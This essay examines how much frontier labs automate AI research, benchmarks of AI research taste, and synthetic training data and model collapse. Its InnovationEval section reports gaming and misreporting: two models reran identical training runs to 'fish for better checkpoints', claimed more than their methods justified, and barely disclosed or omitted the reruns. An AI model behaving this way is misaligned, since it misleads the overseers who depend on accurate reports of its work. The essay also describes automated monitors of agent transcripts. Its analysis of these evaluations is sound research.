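
If the 80% does refer to session time, the long waits show that agents are plentiful compared with human attention. They don't establish that people hold the agents back, although the engineer whose words became Quiroz-Gutierrez's title evidently feels that way. An idle agent costs very little, because a model uses chips mainly while it is producing output, and an employee may keep ten sessions open for the same reason people keep ten browser tabs open. To find out how much the waiting slows research, Anthropic would have to give some of its people fewer agents, or some agents more people, and compare the results.

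The share of staff's interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, which points more directly to a shortage of attention. Managing agents therefore takes up part of the time they save.

The number of agents at work is even less informative. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If that held around the clock, they would run for 720,000 hours a day, the same total as 90,000 people working eight hours each. That clearly does not mean Anthropic had the research output of 90,000 scientists.

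### What OpenAI's agents are used for

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced, measured in tokens, into Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every kind of activity had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

This fits the view that agents build and run things while people decide, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because decisions take very few words. A research director might plan a month's work in one page, and carrying it out might take 100,000 lines of code. Even if an agent made every important decision in the laboratory, planning would still be a tiny part of its output. A better measure would be the share of the plans people adopted that came from an agent.

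Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that those requests moved to. Unlike a count of new code, these declines show agents replacing work that people used to do for each other.

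OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest in data going back to January 2025. The increase coincided with heavier use of its coding agent, Codex. But the company also had far more compute by then, and researchers with more chips would have run more experiments anyway.

### What outsiders can check

All of these numbers are the companies' own reports about themselves. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much of the work AI does, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. They note that several frontier laboratories say AI generates most of their new code. The detailed measurements cover only Anthropic and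 OpenAI, and Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese laboratories may rely on AI more heavily or less heavily.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look by an outsider so far. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October, using internal data, staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting researchers. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". This agrees with Anthropic's statement that none of its measured work is at AL5.

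Readers can check METR's reasoning only in part, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and its stated reason was that this evidence could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the removals. Even with access, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor measures such as the automation index.

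Another approach is to measure the models rather than the work that went into them. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, proposes that companies compare how well their models predict unseen text, using the average loss that pretraining reduces. On OpenAI's main test set, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If the company uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

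Having agents write programs that nobody needs would raise a company's count of code or agent hours, but it wouldn't lower its model's loss. The loss also falls when the company buys more chips or its human researchers have a good idea, though, so a lower loss doesn't show how much AI contributed. To work that out, an outsider would need measurements of both AI activity and loss, and some way to connect them.

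### The five tests of "primary"

AI already works more hours than people do in OpenAI's research organisation. The same is probably true at Anthropic, since even on the most cautious reading of the October study, agents work slightly more hours than the people who direct them. It is less certain whether AI also does most of the work when measured by the human time it replaces, because that requires estimating how long a person would have taken on every task, including tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

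The result of the tasks test depends on what counts as AI "doing" a task. If doing large pieces of it under close direction is enough, AI does more than 90% of Anthropic's tasks. But the weak form of the claim requires most tasks to be at AL4, and only 26% are.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than \$600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days that is \$150,000, probably less than the researcher's pay. At the 90th percentile the figure was over \$7,000 a day, or \$1.75 million a year. A few heavy users can pull the average far above the median, so the total bill for agents might rival the payroll. But OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices. "Researcher" here also includes managers and infrastructure staff, some of whom may have little use for agents.

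Neither company has published what it would gain from one more researcher compared with 1% more agents. The long waits and the growing time spent on supervision suggest that more human attention would be very valuable, and Anthropic is still adding technical staff. We would expect this if human and machine work were hard to substitute for each other in the production function, but also if managers had not yet learned how to let agents run for longer without asking for human input.

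Making a frontier model still requires people but does not require AI. Anthropic built its models up to 2024 with almost no code from Claude, and could presumably do so again, though more slowly. Sarma and colleagues report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, and at OpenAI people choose the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a model.

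People have handed more of the checking to software. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's public chatbot. Other software monitors the agents and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Choosing the direction of research is harder to hand over, because a wrong choice may not show up as an error in any transcript.

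## Whether AI can choose and invent research

Agents can now write, run and often repair the code for an experiment, but somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth the computing power. Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste". *TastyBench*, a post by Mahajan and colleagues on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, describes it as the intuition and judgement that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer.

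A researcher might suspect that a model would reason better if its early training included more mathematics. Mahajan and colleagues use the term "strategic taste" for thinking of such an idea and choosing it over others that need the same chips. They use "tactical taste" for designing a comparison that would show whether the mathematics helped, and for recognising when an apparent gain is only luck or when to give the idea up. Most tests cover only some of these four kinds of judgement, and AI models do much better at some than at others.

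### How much the human choices matter

Clark mostly sees AI research as closer to building with Lego than to discovering general relativity, because most progress comes from enlarging working systems and fixing them. Much of the rest comes from repeating known experiments with different settings, and a machine can search those settings automatically. Clark and Anthropic both cite Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. Clark concludes that fairly uncreative AI systems could still improve themselves, though more slowly than inventive ones would.

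The percentages in Edison's remark measure effort, though, and a decision that takes little effort can determine whether the rest is useful. Suppose agents propose 200 ideas for improving a model, ten of which would work, and the laboratory has enough chips to test 20 of them at a realistic size. Picking 20 at random would yield one that works, on average. A researcher whose picks work a fifth of the time would find four. Even if agents wrote the code instantly, neither number would change, because the chips limit how many ideas the laboratory can test.

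Testing ideas on tiny models could make the researcher's skill less important. If each tiny test takes a fiftieth of the compute of a large one, agents can try all 200 ideas with the compute needed for four large tests. If the tiny tests were always right, the laboratory would find all ten good ideas and hardly need taste. But small tests are sometimes wrong, so the value of taste depends largely on how well they predict the results of large ones. Anthropic's view that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources fits best where small tests are reliable.

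Anthropic also argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, people could spend most of their time on the few percent of the work that sets direction while Claude does the rest, so each researcher would direct far more work than before. That would be enough for the weak form of the claim, in which people still set the direction, but not for the strong form. Anthropic accepts that more compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would need a new idea.

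### Experiments aimed at a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests experiment design separately from coding by dividing the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment in words and interprets the result. The Coder, always the same Claude model, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. Human experts also played the Researcher's part with the same Coder, so programming skill gave no one an advantage.

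The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning a model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, but published one they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible. Each attempt could use 40 hours of chip time over five days. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard.

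Jaffe and Sherburn define a model's compute multiplier on a task as

$$m=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where $s$ is the final score of whichever did worse, and $C(s)$ is the chip time that each took to reach it. If the expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 2. Better taste then has the same effect as a faster chip.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost \$282, compared with \$9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier is a geometric mean across tasks, so a model ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another would get about 2.2. Multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a model with an overall multiplier of 2.3 may still be less efficient than the expert on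 some of them.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, measured against the expert's, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ this much if scores climb quickly at first and then flatten, because a model that does slightly better throughout can then pass the expert's final score many hours early without ending far above it.

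A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from always guessing the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, models won't close 90% of that gap until October 2030, so this kind of judgement is improving far more slowly than the multiplier.

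In the safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, the agents also worked toward a fixed score. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they recovered of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and roughly \$18,000 of compute.

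The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, so the contest was less one-sided than it looks from the percentages. A bigger problem is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Some of the gain probably depended on the particular models in the experiment, as often happens when someone optimises hard for one score.

At about the same time, agents were much weaker on PostTrainBench. In this test, an agent receives a small model that has had only pretraining and has to train it to score as high as possible on a given benchmark. The human standard is the developer's finished version of the same model. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the human versions. Clark described this as about half of the human improvement, which is generous because the models didn't start from zero. *To Train or To Game*, a blog post about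 the benchmark, reports that they already scored 18.1% before the agents trained them, when the prompt included a few worked examples. Measured from that baseline, a score of 28% is only about 30% of the human improvement. These results predate several generations of models, so they show what agents could do in early 2026 better than what they can do now.

### Choosing a next step or a proposal

Anthropic also tested a smaller decision, what to do next in the middle of an investigation. It used 129 moments from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher actually did. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5,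 Anthropic's best model in November 2025, were rated better 51% of the time. Those from Claude Mythos Preview were rated better 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher chose badly, so even a mediocre suggestion could often win. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the time when the researcher chose badly and 20% when the researcher chose well, it would win half of all decisions only if about two thirds of the researcher's choices were bad, and researchers at a leading laboratory presumably do better than that. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments.

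Models have had more trouble choosing between whole projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

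Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, the model got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. The likely reason, according to Baig and colleagues, is that the models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, against the scoring guide's instructions. When they removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

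The 77% figure also makes the human standard look more reliable than it is. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people could discuss and revise their judgements while the models could not. The person who replied agreed but argued that adjusting a model's reasoning effort was a more principled way to let it think longer. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

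Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't measure whether the researchers' favourites would have produced better research. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Still, being good at other tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at this test. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best models at general agent tasks, but they scored near chance.

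### From a question to a finished result

Owen and Bye set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), an early report on Epoch AI's InnovationEval test. They gave agents 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method for post-training, and told them to invent a better one. The human standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

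On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that scored best, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Training results vary by chance. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average even when the method does nothing. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out, so Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves.

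Lack of inventiveness explains only part of this. By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the technique and got the highest score, but it still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but misjudged when to stop and gave up on the right idea after several disappointing experiments.

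SDPO is a demanding standard because Owen and Bye chose a technique they already knew had worked. Many human researchers with 3,000 hours of chip time would presumably also fail to find something as good. The agents' failure to match one successful human discovery therefore doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by a team at Princeton and co-authors, tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days and thousands of dollars for compute and model use. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. R&D World reported scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

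*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's essay on the experiment, explains where the agents went wrong. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but tested them on poor or artificial data and quickly dropped them. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own AI-written reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use.

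Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. But the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, and findings such as unspent budgets and abandoned plans don't depend on a reviewer's preferences.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of general ability. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and does not build frontier models, so these results are less direct evidence about model development than those of the other tests.

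### Why the results disagree

Most of the tests differ in what people settled beforehand and in what the model could learn along the way.

| Test | What people fixed | Feedback during the work | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TasteVal | The task and its score | A score, usually within ten minutes | 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempts |
| Anthropic's supervision project | The problem and the scoring rule | Scores and other agents' findings | 97% of the gap, against 23% for two people |
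| InnovationEval | The starting method and the measures of success | The agent's own training runs | 15% to 35% of a published method's improvement |
| Princeton experiment | The research question | Reviews written by AI | Both papers rejected |
| TASTE | Two finished proposals | None | 60% agreement with researchers, against 77% for people |

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of a fixed goal directly. For four of their tasks, they hid the scoring rule and the practice scores and told the model only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had also been able to see the scoring rule, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with people who couldn't. If Opus 5.5 also lost about half its multiplier, it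 would still roughly match the experts. Hiding the score seems to hurt the models' performance, but probably not enough to explain two outright rejections.

Quick scoring can also take the place of taste, because an agent that can test fifty ideas in a day doesn't need to know beforehand which is best. In TASTE, models have to choose without running any experiments, and most do no better than chance. Frontier research falls between these two cases, because small experiments give quick answers but a laboratory can't try fifty versions of a training run that takes months.

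The need for new ideas is harder to assess. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted. Many adjusted a known recipe or combined published methods, and some changed a published component, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either. Of these, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% changed a published component. On these tasks, people also did well without inventing anything. This gives Clark some support, at least for projects that last a few days. It also means that we can't use TasteVal to determine whether models are worse than people at invention.

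The age of the models explains some of the disagreement, but probably not much of it. InnovationEval's main results are for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while the best TasteVal result is from the newer Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra also fell short on InnovationEval with knowledge of the answer, and Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE although it roughly matched the experts on four TasteVal tasks.

The tests show more consistently that models are poor at judging when to trust a result. Even in TasteVal, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, whereas the people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that. The agents in the Princeton experiment threw out promising ideas because of bad data. A laboratory that let agents work unsupervised would therefore risk building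 on false discoveries and missing real ones.

### Whose ideas went into the newest models

OpenAI has asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named as central to GPT-6 Astra, and said models had helped carry out those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but found it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

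These researchers were judging their own contributions and may have given themselves too much credit. Even so, the idea that needed Codex's change doesn't fit Edison's division between inspiration and perspiration, because a person came up with it but the model supplied the judgement about what was wrong with it.

OpenAI's agents also do much of the interpretation, completing an estimated 58% of analysis tasks on their own between August and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). They still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

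Agents already have much of the judgement that the weak form of the claim requires in projects with a quick and trustworthy score. People would have to supply more of the judgement in other projects, and check the results in every project. The strong form also requires models to choose the problems and to recognise real progress when nobody has defined a score. None of these experiments shows models doing that reliably.

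An OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for much longer, Infobae reports. The evidence is mixed. AI systems' skill at designing experiments toward a known score has been doubling every few months, but most of the models Baig and colleagues tested in August did no better than chance at picking the proposals that researchers prefer.

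## Training text written by models

Building a new model takes good ideas, working code and trillions of tokens of text. People wrote nearly all the text used to train early language models, but models now write a growing share of training text. They rewrite web pages, produce answers that a program can check, and generate output that other models are trained to imitate.

### Rewriting web pages

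A laboratory first filters web pages with a classifier, a small model that scores each page, and keeps the pages that score well. One public classifier, FineWeb-Edu, rates pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality and was trained on ratings from a larger model, Llama 3 70B. A language model then rewrites each remaining page as instructed, for example as a tutorial.

Suppose a page mentions that a town's reservoir holds 9 million litres and that the town uses 300,000 litres a day. The model might write a word problem about how long the water would last without rain, then show the division and give the answer, 30 days. The model adds the question and the reasoning, which a reader of the page would otherwise have to supply.

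Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, measured how much this helps. They trained small models from scratch on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores over 12 tests. The best ordinary web collection gave a score of 13.77. Four kinds of rewriting gave these scores:

| Format of the rewritten pages | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original pages |
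| --- | --- | --- |
| Word problem | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| List of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding original web pages improved results for every format of rewritten text, though barely for word problems. Models trained without them did worse mainly at everyday language and common sense, probably because rewritten text is less varied than the web. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of rewritten text from 10% to 90%, scores peaked between 60% and 80%.

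A larger rewriting model didn't help. Word problems from a model with 1 billion parameters gave a score of 15.31, and those from a model with 27 billion gave 14.76. Tidier output didn't help either. Qwen 3 always wrote a distinct problem and solution, while SmolLM2 finished its solutions only 68% of the time, yet student models learned more from SmolLM2's text. Variety seems to matter more than tidiness, since 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs in a larger sample opened with the same word.

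Word problems and question lists resemble test questions, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format. The student models were also small, and 21 billion tokens is about a thousandth of what a large open model is trained on. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on its largest open model, describes a similar gain at a somewhat larger scale. NVIDIA had a Qwen model write questions about facts in Wikipedia, and added them to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training. That model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40% to 50%. But SimpleQA also consists of short factual questions, so part of this gain may come from practice with the format too.

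### Generating answers and keeping the right ones

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a model can write many solutions, and a program can discard those that end in the wrong number. The surviving solutions, including their reasoning, become training text. If the model is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a fraction $a$ of right solutions and a fraction $b$ of wrong ones, the share of accepted solutions that are right is

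$$q=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

Suppose a model tries 1,000 problems ten times each and is right 20% of the time. It produces 2,000 right solutions and 8,000 wrong ones. A checker that accepts 95% of the right solutions and 5% of the wrong ones keeps 1,900 right and 400 wrong, so 83% of what it keeps is right. The next model can then train on solutions that are right about four times as often as the first model's unfiltered output.

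The same checker does much worse on harder problems. If the model is right only 2% of the time, the checker keeps 190 right solutions and 490 wrong ones, so only 28% of the training text is right. A laboratory therefore needs its most accurate checkers for the problems its models can barely solve. Even comparing final answers lets some bad text through, because a faulty argument can end in the right number.

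NVIDIA's (2026) model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra describes how the company uses models to write training text for mathematics, code and science. NVIDIA starts from existing collections of problems, has models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write solutions, and checks them with compilers and numerical tests. It also discards solutions that keep repeating the same phrases, and some that reflect a nationalistic slant in the model that wrote them.

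Reinforcement learning uses similar checkers but updates the model as it attempts tasks, while generate-and-filter produces a file of text that developers can use to train any later model.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the output of a teacher model. If the laboratory can see the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, it can train the student to match them by minimising

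$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=-\sum_t\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<t})\,\log p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability, $p$ is the student's, $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $v$ runs over all possible tokens. If the laboratory has only the teacher's written answers, it treats them as ordinary training text and minimises the same loss as in pretraining.

After the words "the path was steep and", a teacher might give "muddy" a probability of 60%, "slippery" 30% and "narrow" 10%. If a student gives each word a third, its matching loss at this position is 1.10. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.90 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A single written answer would contain only one of the three words, so a student that imitates answers needs many more examples to learn the same thing. But imitation requires only the access to the teacher that an ordinary customer has.

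The last stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training uses distillation on the model's own attempts at tasks. NVIDIA trained more than ten teacher models, each specialised in one area. As the student, Nemotron wrote the attempts, and the teachers guided it token by token. This helps correct the mistakes the student actually makes, which might never appear in a teacher's answers.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Chinese officials defended it in July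 as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have been catching up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

The Chinese officials are right that the technique is standard. NVIDIA lists China's Qwen and DeepSeek, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among the models that wrote its training data. The dispute is about permission and scale. If the American official is right about the effect, one company's models can be a major input to another's, at least when the second company is behind, because the leading laboratory has no stronger model to copy.

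### How much of the data is machine-made

The best figures come from companies that publish their training recipes. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for it and assembled a mix of 20 trillion, and the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens from that mix. About 6.5 trillion of the generated tokens were rewritten web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion were code. If all the generated tokens went into the mix, models wrote about 40% of it.

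NVIDIA says Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data totals 14.8 trillion tokens in 226 datasets. The synthetic pretraining datasets whose sizes it gives add up to about 1.6 trillion tokens, or 11% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because NVIDIA doesn't give sizes for many of the other synthetic datasets. In its technical report, NVIDIA says that filtered and synthetic web pages together made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and 38% of the last 5 trillion, but it doesn't separate the two. The synthetic share is much larger after pretraining. NVIDIA describes the data for the next stage, instruction tuning, as synthetic in every subject it names.

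No comparable figure is public for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the sources they must disclose. But Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* points out that developers filling in the official template state whether they used each source, not how much of it they used. The template's largest size category for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", covers both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an open model with 3 billion parameters.

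Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 marks the largest category and lists synthetic text among its content types. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company also mentions data it "generated internally", which could include text written by its staff as well as by Claude.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades these summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries and 46 models that should have one but apparently don't. The summary for GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes ambiguous wording, especially about synthetic data, even though the template has fields for it. California also has a disclosure law, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California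 Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general.

### Model collapse

The best-known objection to machine-made data is that models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues argued this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

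*Context Collapse* (2026) describes two stages in which models first lose rare cases, then produce narrower output until it no longer resembles the original data. The early losses come from sampling. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of human text, and each generation learns from 10,000 words that the previous one wrote. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first synthetic dataset. If it doesn't appear, a model trained only on that dataset would have no examples of it to learn from, so the word would probably never come back.

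*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for data that follow a bell curve in several dimensions. If each generation learns only from the previous one's output, the expected distance from the true distribution after $T$ generations is at least

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{T^2 d}{128\pi n}\right)$$

where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions and $n$ is the smallest number of samples in any generation. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, the bound is only 0.0025 after ten generations but 0.22 after a hundred. The real damage could be greater, since this is a minimum. The proof also assumes that nobody keeps any real data, and the same work finds that keeping even 1% changes the picture.

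Laboratories still use web data when they train a new model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for models that train on synthetic data alone, but reports that accumulating real data across generations, instead of replacing it, reduces the problem. But *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Niklaus and colleagues nevertheless found gains with 60% to 80% synthetic text. The two results can be compatible because the proof is about what happens as the amount of data grows, while Niklaus and colleagues trained one generation on a fixed and fairly small amount. Their synthetic text also stayed close to real pages. Their experiments therefore don't rule out a slow decline over many generations.

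Filtering is the other defence. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic data did much better than unchecked data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset. However, *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that a checker doesn't so much prevent collapse as move it. Over many generations, the training data drift towards whatever the checker prefers, including its mistakes. If the checker's judgements differ from the truth by an amount $\varepsilon$, and rewards are at most $C$, the guarantee on true performance is

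$$\text{true reward}\ \ge\ \text{reward by the checker}-C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

With $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, a model that the checker scores at 0.9 is guaranteed a true score of only 0.7. Making the checker's error four times smaller halves that gap. Filtering with the checker is still better than unfiltered training, because a laboratory can measure the checker's error on separate examples and try to reduce it.

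*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) objects that much of the optimistic work assumes a checker that can tell real data from synthetic, and that organisations with separate, fragmented datasets don't have one. Collapse therefore looks manageable in mathematics and code, but more serious in subjects where answers are hard to check.

### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

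A student model that perfectly copied its teacher would only be as good as the teacher. To do better, it needs information that the teacher's ordinary output doesn't contain. In generate-and-filter, the checker provides this information.

More computation can help even without a checker. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers. In a hundred attempts, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. A second model trained on the most common answers can then learn to give the right answer in one attempt instead of a hundred. This fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the first model gives the same wrong number 45% of the time, that number will usually be the most common answer, and training on it reinforces the error.

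The information in rewritten web pages comes from the people who wrote the originals, which explains why Niklaus and colleagues found so little benefit from large rewriting models. Their biggest student model, with 6.2 billion parameters, scored 16.85 when trained on text from a rewriting model with 1 billion parameters and 16.69 when trained on text from one with 27 billion. If the student's knowledge had come mainly from the rewriting model, the larger one should have led to a higher score.

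A student model can also learn from several teachers. Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from specialist models in different areas, so it could cover more subjects than each of them even without beating any specialist in its own area.

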